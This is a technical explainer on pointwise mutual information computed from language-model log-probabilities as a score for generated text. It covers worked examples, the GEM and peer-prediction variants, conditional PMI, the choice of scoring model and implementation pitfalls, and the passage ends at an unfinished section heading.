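# Pointwise mutual information from language-model log-probabilities as a score for generated text

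## What the score measures

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the association between two particular events by comparing how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Linguists have long used it to find words that tend to appear together. In work on language models, the two events are whole texts: an input, such as a question, and an output, such as a system's answer. The score is the log-probability that a language model gives the output with the input present, minus the log-probability it gives the same output with the input absent. An output that would suit any input scores about zero, and one that fits this input and few others scores well above zero. The score is appealing because it doesn't require a correct answer for comparison. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) applied it to machine-written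 reviews of research papers, a task with no correct answer.

### The log-probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software cuts a text. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These next-token probabilities are enough to give a probability to a whole text, by the chain rule: multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. For an output y of n tokens and an input x,

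p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The product of several hundred next-token probabilities can be too small for a computer to store, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The log-probability of a text is the natural logarithm of its probability, which equals the sum of the logarithms of its next-token probabilities. A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.2 and log-probability −0.693 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.609. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values closer to zero mean the text is more probable.

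Although a good answer should be probable, log p(y|x) alone is an imperfect score because it favors short texts. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so the score cannot rise as a text grows. Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, object that the shorter of two replies with the same meaning scores higher. The usual correction is to divide by the number of tokens, one of several methods that *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) compares.

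A sentence's log-probability depends heavily on how common its message is, even after dividing by length. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) reports log-probabilities for pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The log-probabilities of the two sentences were correlated across pairs, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning.

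In conversation, scoring replies by log-probability favours stock phrases. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and examined how it ranked possible replies. To a question about its name, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91 and "My name is Robert" −1.55. To a question about its age, "I don't know" had −0.79 and "Twenty-five" −1.64. These are averages, so length doesn't explain the differences. Li and colleagues attribute the effect at least partly to frequency, since 0.45% of the training sentences contain "I don't know", which is a lot for one phrase, while any particular informative reply is rare.

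### Subtracting what the output would have had anyway

PMI takes the commonness of the output out of the figure:

PMI(x; y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y).

The first part is the conditional term and the second is the unconditional term. Here p(y) is the probability of the output averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.

A small example with exact probabilities shows how the score behaves. A system receives one of two inputs, equally often, and gives one of three outputs. Output a is the usual answer to input 1, output b is the usual answer to input 2, and output g is a generic reply that is equally likely after either input.

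| Output | p(y\|input 1) | p(y\|input 2) | p(y) | log p(y\|input 1) | PMI with input 1 | PMI with input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.357 | 0.560 | −1.386 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −2.303 | −1.386 | 0.560 |
| g | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0 | 0 |

After input 1, output a is 1.75 times as probable as it is overall, so its PMI is the logarithm of 1.75, or 0.560. Output b is a quarter as probable as it is overall, so its PMI is −1.386. Output g is as probable as it is overall, so its PMI is zero. It would still be zero if g had a probability of 0.9 after both inputs, and Guo and colleagues note the same of any one-size-fits-all reply. A reply that would be right for a different input can have a negative PMI, which puts it below the generic reply.

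In the table, a has the highest log-probability after input 1. Log-probability starts to favour the dull reply g when a and b can each be worded in four equally probable ways. Each wording of a then has probability 0.175 after input 1, less than the 0.2 of g, and the same happens to b after input 2. A system that picks the most probable output will therefore answer g to both inputs, although 80% of the probability lies on the other replies. The PMI of each wording of a is unchanged, because its unconditional probability has also fallen by a factor of four, to 0.1, and 0.175/0.1 is still 1.75.

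Human data can produce far larger values. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) gives an example from an experiment where people saw a cue word and answered with the first word that came to mind. When the cue was SHOVE, 94% of people answered PUSH, which makes up only 0.05% of answers across all cues. The PMI is log(0.94/0.0005), or 7.54 nats.

Both terms are sums over the same tokens, so PMI is too. Each token contributes the amount by which the input changes its log-probability, given the tokens before it. Extending a reply raises the total if the added detail fits the input and lowers it if the detail fits other inputs better.

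PMI is also symmetric. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, write it in three equal forms:

log [p(y|x) / p(y)] = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] = log [p(x|y) / p(x)].

The last form is the most helpful for evaluation because it expresses the score as a measure of how well the output identifies the input. For someone who sees only the output, a raises the probability of input 1 from 0.5 to 0.875, which is again a ratio of 1.75. Output g leaves the probability at 0.5, and output b lowers it to 0.125. If the input was in fact 1, output b would mislead anyone trying to guess it. Finn and Lizier call such an event misinformative.

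PMI also has an upper limit. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, derives that it cannot exceed −log p(x) or −log p(y), because two events cannot occur together more often than either occurs at all. With two equally likely inputs, no output can score above log 2, or 0.693 nats, and output a scores most of that maximum. The limit is higher for rare events than for common ones, so scores from datasets with very different inputs or outputs are not directly comparable.

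### Mutual information as the average

Mutual information (MI) is the expected PMI over the true joint distribution of inputs and outputs. In the example the average for input 1 is

0.7 × 0.560 + 0.1 × (−1.386) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.253 nats.

Input 2 gives the same figure with a and b exchanged, so the MI is 0.253 nats. Identifying the input with certainty would take 0.693 nats, so an output provides, on average, a little over a third of the information needed.

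A single PMI score can be negative, but the true average cannot. For any positive number z, log z is at most z − 1. Substituting p(y)/p(y|x) for z and averaging over the outputs that follow a given input, each weighted by p(y|x), turns the right-hand side into the sum of p(y) over those outputs minus one, which is at most zero. The left-hand side becomes the negative of the average PMI, so the average PMI is at least zero. Over the whole distribution, it is zero only when inputs and outputs are independent, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. For example, a system that always answered g would have a log-probability of zero, the highest possible, and an MI of zero.

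The argument holds only if the weights in the average come from the same distribution as the two terms. In practice, both the weights and the terms are approximate. Xu and colleagues estimate MI as the mean PMI over a dataset, with both terms computed by a language model, which introduces estimation error.

A pair of outcomes can have a high PMI even when the MI between the variables is low. Williams shows this with old smallpox figures from Sheffield, where 11.7% of the patients were unvaccinated. After conversion from bits to nats, the PMI between being unvaccinated and dying is 1.59, and the MI between vaccination and survival is 0.07. Williams then rescales the table so that half the patients are unvaccinated, keeping the same odds ratio, a measure of association that does not depend on how common each event is. The PMI falls to 0.60 and the MI doubles to 0.14. Being unvaccinated and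 dying were both uncommon in the original table, so their PMI could be large, but the pair had little weight in the average that gives the MI.

A high PMI means that the output is much more probable with this input than without it or, equivalently, that the output would help someone pick this input out from the others. It does not mean that the output is true, well written or useful, and a false answer with the right particulars can score highly. An output can also score highly without adding anything to the input. Suppose a system repeats its input word for word one time in a thousand and never produces that text after any other input. The copy then identifies the input completely, and its PMI is −log p(x), the highest value that any output for that input can have. Guo and colleagues write that a reply which merely copies the context gets a low PMI because it contains no new information,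 but this does not follow from the formula. A correct output can also have a low PMI. If "yes" is the answer to half of all the questions in a dataset, a correct "yes" can never score more than 0.693 nats.

### From word pairs to dull chatbots

Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory defined the averages directly. Finn and Lizier credit the first explicit treatment of the pointwise quantity to Woodward and Davies, who derived it from two axioms about how information adds. *The statistical theory of information* (Fano, 1959) dates their paper to 1952. Fano later derived the pointwise quantity from four postulates and then took the expectation. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) points out that this leads to the same averages as Shannon's route. Fano called the pointwise quantity "mutual information" and its expectation "average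 mutual information". The names have since shifted, so "mutual information" in an older paper may mean either quantity. The IEEE Information Theory Society's website still uses Fano's definitions.

In 1990 Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, applied Fano's formula to newspaper text to help dictionary-makers. They counted how often one word followed another within a five-word window in 15 million words of Associated Press copy. "Doctors" came before "nurses" 30 times, which gave a score of 10.7 bits, or 7.4 nats. "Doctor" before "with" scored 0.96 bits. Their version is not quite symmetric because they took word order into account. In a larger sample, "doctors" preceded "nurses" 99 times and followed it 10 times.

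Counting limited what they could measure. They discarded pairs that occurred five times or fewer, because the ratio becomes unstable at small counts, and they could rarely establish a strongly negative score. Two words that each appear ten times per million should occur together by chance once in ten billion, and no corpus of the time was large enough to show that they occurred together less often than that. Counting fails for whole texts, because most texts of any real length occur only once. A language model avoids this problem by assigning a probability to any sequence of tokens, including one that nobody has written before.

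Li and colleagues used this to attack the dull replies described above. They borrowed the idea of maximum mutual information from speech recognition, where it dates from 1986, and chose the reply with the highest value of

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y),

where λ sets how heavily to penalise generic text. At λ = 1 this is PMI. The subtracted term turned out to penalise fluent replies along with generic ones, and some ungrammatical sentences came out on top, so they applied it only to the first few words. They also tried a version that follows from the symmetry of PMI, (1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y), in which a second model predicts the message from the reply. Nobody can compute that last term until the reply is complete, so this version could only rerank a list of finished candidates. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) counts the training of the reverse model among its costs.

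The method made replies much more varied. On film dialogue, four stock phrases made up 32% of the ordinary model's replies. The first version roughly tripled the number of distinct words per word generated, from 0.0056 to 0.0184, and raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, from 1.28 to 1.74. On Twitter conversations, the reranking version raised the distinct-word figure from 0.023 to 0.051 and BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22. Human judges also modestly preferred the reranked replies to the ordinary model's. However, they were told to prefer the more specific reply, so their preference is better evidence that the method produces specific replies than that it produces good ones.

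## Choosing what to condition on, which text to score and which model scores it

Li and colleagues' reranking method judged a reply partly by how well it predicted the message, which reverses the usual order. Every PMI score involves a choice of this kind, because one text goes into the prompt and a model scores the tokens of the other. The two texts don't have to be an input and its output. Evaluators also compare a candidate, the response under evaluation, with a reference, another response to the same task. With c for the candidate and r for the reference, the common designs are:

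| Text scored | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The output, given its input | log p(y\|x) − log p(y) | Does the output fit this input better than it fits inputs in general? |
| A reference, given the candidate | log p(r\|c) − log p(r) | How much does the candidate reveal about what someone else said of the same task? |
| The input, given the output | log p(x\|y) − log p(x) | How much of the input could a reader recover from the output? |

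Scoring the output is the most direct test of whether a system's outputs are specific to their inputs, and it needs no other data.

### Scoring a reference: GEM and GPPM

Xu and colleagues applied their Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM) to paper reviews. Given two reviews of the same paper by people who did not confer, a language model computes the log-probability of one, the reference, first with the other, the candidate, in its prompt and then with "Not Available" in the candidate's place. If the candidate makes the reference more probable, the two reviews have something in common, which presumably came from the paper. The paper itself never enters the prompt, which helps when inputs are long.

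The reference doesn't have to be correct or even very good. Xu and colleagues prove this for two candidates when one is a noisier version of the other, such as a review with half its sentences deleted. With enough data, the better candidate's mean score can fall below the worse one's by at most ε, the scoring model's error measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The proof doesn't cover the more common comparison, between two candidates that each include something the other misses.

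The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, which *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses as the basis for a family of scores. By this theorem, rewriting a candidate without looking at the task again cannot raise its true MI with the reference. The theorem also implies that if candidate and reference are independent given the task, no candidate can share more information with the reference than the task itself does. A "review" that copied out the entire paper would therefore reach the maximum, so scoring a reference doesn't remove the reward for copying.

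The references must also contain information of their own. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, the method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

GEM grew out of a scheme for paying reviewers. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed rewarding a person according to how well their report predicts a colleague's report on the same item. The scheme needed the joint distribution of the two reports, which is a small table if reports say only "good" or "bad" but which nobody can write down for free text. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, had a language model supply the probabilities. Their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) pays according to

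log p(r|c),

with nothing subtracted. The logarithm has a useful property here: the expected score is highest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. A reviewer who expects the colleague to be careful and honest therefore does best, on average, by being careful and honest too. Lu and colleagues prove that this holds approximately if the model's predictions are accurate enough.

They also built a version for models whose token probabilities aren't available. It splits the colleague's review into separate judgments and asks a chat model to rate, from −3 to 3, how far the candidate contradicts or supports each one. They use the sum of the ratings in place of the PMI.

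### Scoring the input

Scoring the input suits summaries and other outputs that ought to preserve what they describe. Woodrow and Piech tried it on summaries that a teacher wrote of 100 students. The teacher read four successive versions of each student's program and briefly described what the student understood. A good summary should make the student's code more probable than a generic summary would. They tested each summary on the code the teacher had read and on a later attempt the teacher hadn't seen. The later attempt is the harder test because copying details from the code the teacher read isn't enough to pass it.

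Choosing a direction to suit the quality under test predates these methods. *BARTScore* (2021) evaluates a text by the probability that a model generates it from other texts, or generates them from it. Swapping the two changes which quality the score measures. BARTScore does not subtract an unconditional term.

### Why the two directions disagree

True PMI is symmetric, but a language model's estimates need not agree in the two directions, because they concern different strings. One calculation uses the model's probability for the input followed by the output, and the other uses its probability for the output followed by the input. The chain rule keeps each calculation consistent with itself, but nothing in training forces the two to match. Rearranging the four terms shows that the gap between the PMI estimates equals the gap between the two joint log-probabilities:

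[log p(y|x) − log p(y)] − [log p(x|y) − log p(x)] = [log p(x) + log p(y|x)] − [log p(y) + log p(x|y)].

Xu and colleagues compared the joint probabilities computed in the two orders for 5,328 pairs of reviews, where both reviews in a pair were of the same paper. The rank correlation was 0.943, where 1 would mean that both orders rank the pairs identically. This is only limited evidence of symmetry. A high correlation is almost guaranteed, because a joint log-probability depends mostly on the combined length of the two texts, which is the same in either order. Suppose log p(x) is −500, log p(y) is −520, log p(y|x) is −495 and log p(x|y) is −485. The joint log-probabilities are then −995 and −1,005, only 1% apart, but the PMI estimates are 25 and 15 nats.

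One cause of disagreement is that some orders are rare in training text. Questions usually come before answers, so models train on fewer examples of the reverse. Ren, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *C-PMI*, saw a possible sign of this when they scored 455 chatbot replies with a conversation model. Their measure estimates the information shared by the conversation so far and the reply. With the conversation first, its average correlation with human ratings of eight qualities was 0.239. Averaging each score with its reply-first counterpart lowered the correlation to 0.230. Ren and colleagues suspect that the swapped dialogue was unnatural and that the model estimated its probability badly. The difference is small, and the averaged score did slightly better on one quality, how interesting the reply was.

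A practitioner should therefore pick the direction that fits the question, write a prompt that makes that order natural ("Here is a summary. Write the article."), and not mix scores from the two directions.

### When the subtraction matters

GPPM leaves out the unconditional term and GEM subtracts it. If both use the same model, prompts and references, they put systems in the same order. Let systems A and B each respond to the same n tasks, with reference rᵢ for task i. System A's mean score is

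(1/n) Σ log p(rᵢ|cᵢ) − (1/n) Σ log p(rᵢ),

where cᵢ is A's response to task i. The second sum contains no response from A, so it has the same value for B and disappears when one mean is subtracted from the other. Two tasks are enough to show it:

| | log p(r) | log p(r\|A) | log p(r\|B) | PMI, A | PMI, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | −200 | −180 | −185 | 20 | 15 |
| Task 2 | −120 | −112 | −110 | 8 | 10 |
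| Mean | −160 | −146 | −147.5 | 14 | 12.5 |

System A leads by 1.5 nats with or without the subtraction, so even a very poor estimate of log p(r) doesn't affect the comparison. If the estimate were 50 nats too low on both tasks, the means would be 64 and 62.5, and the lead would still be 1.5. Xu and colleagues use this cancellation in their proof. Lu and colleagues use it to argue that subtracting a term reviewers can't influence doesn't change their incentives. Anyone who only wants to rank systems on a shared set of references can skip the unconditional term and save the computation.

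This holds only for differences between systems on the same references. In the example, A's mean is 12% higher than B's with the good estimate and 2% higher with the bad one, so percentage differences mean little. Comparisons between tasks also need the subtraction. System A's response to task 1 gives more information about its reference (20 nats against 8), yet the conditional term is far lower for task 1 because that reference is less probable to begin with.

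The same problem arises when candidates are scored against different references. Xu and colleagues scored about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals, using the other reviews of the same proposal as references. The log-probability of the references given the candidate had a rank correlation of 0.164 with an instructor's grades, and the version with the subtraction had a correlation of 0.300. Other differences between the two implementations may explain part of the gap.

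Log p(x) also cancels when the input is scored, because all systems receive the same inputs. This helps diagnose a failure that Woodrow and Piech found when they ran GEM on the student summaries with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The teacher's summary scored above a generic one in only 27% of comparisons on the code the teacher had read and 18% on later code, while guessing would give 50% in either case. Both summaries were scored on the same program, so the unconditional term can't have caused the failure. The model must have given the students' code a higher probability after the generic summary in most comparisons. The teacher's summaries did contain useful information, since a method that asked a chat model to divide probability between possible programs ranked them first in 88% and 74% of comparisons.

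When the scored text is the system's own output, the unconditional term differs between systems, and subtracting it can reverse their ranking. Suppose A gives a specific answer with log p(y|x) = −30 and log p(y) = −48, while B gives a stock answer with −12 and −14. B scores 18 nats higher on the conditional term alone, but A has the higher PMI, 18 nats to 2. Errors in estimating log p(y) also no longer cancel when the systems are compared. If the estimate for A's answer were −31, A's PMI would fall to 1 nat and B would rank higher.

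Without the subtraction, deleting part of a text can raise its score. Xu and colleagues computed the log-probability of a review given a reference, then deleted every other sentence of the review. The score rose by 0.63 standard deviations, as expected if each extra token lowers it.

### Conditional PMI and GEM-S

Two reviews of a paper on protein folding will both mention proteins, and GEM gives credit for that. Conditional PMI removes the credit for anything already contained in a third text z, by putting z in the prompt for both terms:

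PMI(c; r|z) = log p(r|c, z) − log p(r|z).

GEM-S is GEM with a synopsis of the task, usually the paper's abstract, as z. For example, a reference might have a log-probability of −150 with an empty prompt and −138 with the abstract in the prompt.

| Candidate | log p(r\|c) | log p(r\|c, z) | PMI | Conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises the experiments | −130 | −126 | 20 | 12 |
| Restates the abstract | −139 | −138 | 11 | 0 |

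The restatement earns 11 nats for naming the topic. Once the abstract is in both prompts, it adds nothing and scores zero.

The choice of z decides what counts as already known. For restaurant reviews, Xu and colleagues used the restaurant's categories. For reviews of papers, they used either the abstract alone or the abstract plus a list of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's own authors mention. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the scoring model, paper reviews by Claude 3 Opus averaged 25.8 nats under GEM, 11.5 given the abstract, and 5.9 given the abstract and the list. More than half of the original score therefore came from material that the abstract already supplied.

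The ranking changed too. Several large language models scored above human reviewers under GEM and with the abstract as z, but human reviewers came first when z was the longer synopsis. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models are good at repeating what authors say about their own work, which human reviewers tend to leave out.

Adding more to z helps only up to a point. If z were the complete paper and the two reviewers were independent given the paper, the true conditional PMI of every candidate would be zero, however perceptive the candidate was. An estimate might still be positive, because a language model cannot infer from a paper everything an expert would say about it, but the estimate would then measure that gap in the model's ability. Conditioning can also raise a score. The remark "I doubt the second claim in the abstract" predicts little on its own but much more when z includes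 the abstract, which shows what the claim is.

Lu and colleagues introduced the synopsis in GSPPM, a version of GPPM that scores log p(r|c, z), to avoid rewarding reviews that someone could write from the abstract alone. GSPPM ranks systems in the same order as GEM-S when they share references, because log p(r|z) is then the same for every system. In Lu and colleagues' theory, if lazy reviewers know exactly what the synopsis contains, conditioning on it lowers their expected score towards that of people who did no work, while careful reviewers keep the same guaranteed lead over lazy ones. Ren and colleagues' dialogue score is another conditional PMI. Its third text is a follow-up remark such as "That's really interesting!", taken from the lists that FED, an earlier dialogue metric, supplies for each quality under test.

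### Removing style before scoring

Conditioning on a synopsis removes the effect of shared topic from the score, but not the effect of shared style. If the candidate and the reference both use numbered lists and the same stock phrases, the candidate raises the probability of many tokens in the reference even if they share no opinions. Xu and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite both texts before scoring, a step they took from Lu and colleagues. The rewritten text puts each judgment on its own line, beginning with "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests". They instruct GPT-4o to keep the lines concise and omit specifics such as topics, methods, findings and mathematical symbols. GEM without this step is called GEM-raw.

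By the data-processing inequality, rewriting each text separately cannot increase the true MI between them. The practitioner discards information on purpose, hoping to keep the part that matters, but the rewriting may also remove useful details. For example, "The proof of the second lemma assumes what it sets out to show" could become "The reviewer criticizes the proof", and so could a mistaken objection to the same proof. Tasks where details decide quality, such as medical answers, would need different rewriting instructions.

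The choice of rewriting model also affects the scores. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.2 90B, the systems' new scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with their old ones. For a fair comparison, every text should go through the same model with the same instructions.

### Choosing the scoring model

Scoring requires the probability of every token in a text that the scoring model may not have written. Xu, Lu and colleagues note that some commercial services don't provide these probabilities, so the scoring model is often an open one run on the evaluator's own machines. If the generator is open, it could also score its own text.

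Using the generator answers a narrower question. Let q be the generator's distribution over outputs and p the scoring model's. If the generator samples its outputs from q, their expected PMI under p is

MI under q − average KL divergence of q(y|x) from p(y|x) + KL divergence of q(y) from p(y).

When the generator scores itself, both divergences are zero and the result is the MI between its inputs and outputs, if the unconditional term is exact. With a separate scoring model, the score falls when that model assigns low probability to the generator's response to an input, and rises when the output is unusual regardless of the input. A peculiar writing style adds about equally to both divergences, so its effect largely cancels.

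The example from the previous section shows how much the two results can differ. Suppose a faulty system swaps the usual answers, giving b to input 1 and a to input 2 with probability 0.7. Its outputs are as specific to their inputs as before, so its mean score under its own probabilities is still 0.253 nats. With the original, correct system as the scoring model, the mean is 0.7 × (−1.386) + 0.1 × 0.560 = −0.914 nats. Self-scoring can detect whether outputs depend on inputs, but not whether they do so in a sensible way.

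Comparing several generators calls for a separate scoring model, because a model tends to give high probabilities to text from related models. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that scores computed with BART and T5 strongly favoured generators built on the same model. The bias was weaker in a version that used a reference. The paper advises against using the same pretrained model as both generator and scorer, and against using a scorer that is related to only some of the systems being compared. According to *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023), higher scores caused by this bias don't necessarily mean better text.

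Both papers studied plain log-probabilities. PMI should be less affected, because a phrase familiar to the model is more probable both with and without the input, so part of the effect cancels. But a generator that picks its most probable output for each input selects for a high conditional log-probability, which inflates the PMI it assigns to its own output.

GEM has some further protection against a model favoring its own output, because the text it scores was not written by the system being evaluated. When Llama 3.1 70B was the scoring model, its own reviews ranked eighth out of 20 systems, which gives no sign of a large advantage.

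Another choice is between a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat-tuned one, trained further to follow instructions and give replies that people like. GEM's prompt tells the model that it is the second reviewer of a paper, and a chat-tuned model is more likely to act on that. Xu and colleagues used the chat-tuned Llama 3.1, and Lu and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2.

The extra training can make token probabilities less trustworthy. Woodrow and Piech cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, who found that the confidence such models state in words is better calibrated than their token probabilities. Overconfidence doesn't cancel in the subtraction. If the scoring model in the earlier example is made overconfident by squaring its conditional probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, the PMI of the usual answer rises from 0.560 to 0.673, that of the unusual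 one falls from −1.386 to −3.219, and the mean over the system's actual outputs falls from 0.253 to 0.149. A base model is the natural first choice when the output continues the input, as in a story or a dialogue. For a prompt full of instructions, it is worth running both kinds of model to check whether the conclusion changes.

The size of the scoring model has a large effect on the scores but little effect on how the systems rank. Xu and colleagues scored the 20 systems with the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.93 for GEM, 0.92 for GEM-S with the abstract and 0.90 for GEM-S with the longer synopsis. Individual systems still changed rank. Claude 2, for example, was third with the small model and seventh with the large one.

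Scores were more than twice as high with the small model, at 60.9 nats for Claude 3 Opus against 25.8 with the large one. The gap between the best and worst systems also grew, from 11.0 nats with the large model to 20.3 with the small one. Since that gap doesn't depend on the unconditional term, the term can't explain all of the increase in scores. Given the longer synopsis, Google's Gemini Pro scored −0.3 with the large model and 9.5 with the small one, so even whether its reviews added anything depended on the scoring model. Tables should never present scores from different scoring models as if they were on the same scale.

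Agreement on system averages is also weak evidence of agreement on single texts, where errors don't average out. Woodrow and Piech compared the models' conditional probabilities with the share of people who chose each label for a pair of sentences. The rank correlation was 0.55 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.15 for the smaller one.

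## Computing the log-probability of an output given its input

Computing the conditional term log p(y|x) takes one run of the scoring model, with no text generation. The evaluator gives the model the input followed by the output, then adds up the log-probabilities of the output's tokens only. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* describes this procedure for multiple-choice tests, where the input is the question and the output is a possible answer, but it works for any output.

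The evaluator formats the input up to the point where a reply would begin, converts it to tokens, appends the output's tokens and runs the model over the combined sequence. Because the model predicts the next token at each position, the log-probability of an output token is found at the position before it. The conditional term is the sum of these log-probabilities over the output's tokens, excluding the input's.

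```
def log_prob(prompt_ids, output_ids):
    ids  = prompt_ids + output_ids
    logp = log_softmax(model(ids))      # one row per position
    n    = len(prompt_ids)
    return sum(logp[n + j - 1][output_ids[j]]
               for j in range(len(output_ids)))

output_ids    = tokenize(output)        # once, for both runs
conditional   = log_prob(tokenize(format(input)), output_ids)
unconditional = log_prob(tokenize(format("")), output_ids)
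pmi           = conditional - unconditional
```

The code uses a blank input for the unconditional term, which is one of several ways to estimate it. Suppose the input is "When does the museum open?" and the output is "It opens at noon." With invented log-probabilities, the two runs might give:

| Token | With the input | Without the input | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.9 | −3.1 | 2.2 |
| opens | −0.4 | −6.8 | 6.4 |
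| at | −0.3 | −1.5 | 1.2 |
| noon | −3.6 | −4.4 | 0.8 |
| . | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sum | −5.4 | −16.1 | 10.7 |

More than half of the PMI comes from "opens", which reuses a word from the question. The word that answers the question, "noon", adds only 0.8 nats, and a wrong opening time would probably score about as well.

Printing such a table for a few input-output pairs is the quickest way to find mistakes in the code, because many mistakes produce a pattern across the tokens.

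| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The sum includes the input's tokens | PMI is strongly negative, and more so for longer inputs |
| The code reads each token at its own position, not the one before | Ordinary words such as "at" have log-probabilities of −10 or lower |
| The blank run has nothing before the first token, and the code counts the missing figure as zero | The PMI of the first token equals its conditional log-probability, so it is never positive |
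| A length limit cuts off the end of the output in the conditional run only | The two runs have different token counts, and PMI is too high for long inputs |

The first token's log-probability can be missing because a model needs at least one earlier token to predict from. Most models have a special start-of-text token for this purpose. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the list of log-probabilities for a supplied text can contain an empty entry, which the evaluator's code must not turn into a zero.

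Most position mistakes can be caught by generating a reply with the scoring model, taking the most probable token at each step, and then scoring that reply with the same prompt. Each token in the reply should rank first in the model's predictions at the position before it, except where two tokens are nearly tied.

This test is worth running on published code too. The open-source library LM-Polygraph measures how uncertain a model is about its outputs. Its *lm_polygraph.estimators.pointwise_mutual_information module* provides PMI for each token and as an average over the output. The code for the unconditional term, in *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_lm_probs*, appears to look up each token at its own position, where the model predicts the next token. The result would be the probability that the token immediately repeats, which is usually tiny, so the unconditional term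 would be far too low and the PMI too high.

### Where the input meets the output

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " noon" and "noon" are different tokens. If a plain-text prompt ends in "Answer:", the output should start with the space. When the prompt itself includes the trailing space, the output starts with "noon", which rarely follows a separate space token in training text. The first token of any output then gets a very low conditional log-probability.

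A token can also span the boundary between input and output. If the input ends in "https:" and the output begins with "//", a tokenizer may encode "://" as a single token that spans both. Comparing token counts reveals this, because the joined text has fewer tokens than its two parts. The code above avoids the problem by tokenizing the parts separately and joining the lists. Services that accept only text don't allow this. NVIDIA explains that, with these services, the evaluator's own software tokenizes the text to find where the output starts, so it needs the model's exact tokenizer.

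The same string can be split into tokens in several ways. A generator might write "noon" as "no" and "on", while the tokenizer, given the finished text, produces one token. The less usual split has a much lower probability. If one run uses the generator's tokens and the other uses a fresh tokenization, the PMI includes that difference, and every later token is compared with the wrong one. LM-Polygraph scores the original tokens if converting them to text and back gives a shorter list. It is safest to use the same list of output tokens in both runs.

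### Templates, end tokens and long inputs

Chat-tuned models take input in a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) computed PMI for 481 models. They used each model's own chat template in both the conditional and unconditional runs, and left the user's message empty in the unconditional run.

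Leaving the template out of the unconditional run inflates the PMI of the first token. Without the template, "It" might have a log-probability of −9.3 instead of −3.1, which would raise its PMI from 2.2 to 8.4 and the total from 10.7 to 16.9. The extra 6.2 nats come from the template, which marks the start of a reply. Other outputs get the same excess, including those paired with the wrong input.

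Text that appears in both prompts counts as already known, like the synopsis in conditional PMI. This includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. If the same system prompt names the museum in both runs, an output's being about the museum doesn't raise its score. Some templates also insert a system prompt that the evaluator never wrote. For example, the template that Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) used for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* begins by stating the model's name and maker. It's worth printing the complete prompt for both runs at least once to catch such additions. Oyama and colleagues list prompt templates among the choices that can affect their results, so a report of PMI scores should include the template.

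The end-of-text token marks the output as complete. Including it in the sum gives the log-probability of exactly the reply "It opens at noon.", whereas leaving it out also counts longer replies that begin with that sentence and go on to discuss ticket prices. The definition of MI requires probabilities that add up to one over all possible replies, which they do only if the end token is included. The end token usually changes the PMI little, but it can matter when a reply stops too soon. After a request for an essay, the end token following "Yes." might have a log-probability of −7, compared with −2 after a blank input, which lowers the PMI by 5 nats.

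A chat model may end its turn with a different token from the one that ends a document. Using the wrong one gives the last token an extremely low log-probability in both runs. The end token also has a low log-probability if a length limit cut the reply off mid-sentence, in which case it is better to leave it out.

Long inputs can exceed the number of tokens that the model or the software accepts. Some programs then drop the beginning of the text, which often contains the instructions, without warning. The score becomes the PMI between the output and the rest of the input. A plot of PMI against input length shows this as a sudden drop at the limit. Evaluators can avoid this truncation by counting tokens before the run and either excluding pairs that are too long or shortening every input by the same stated rule.

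### Outputs sampled at another temperature

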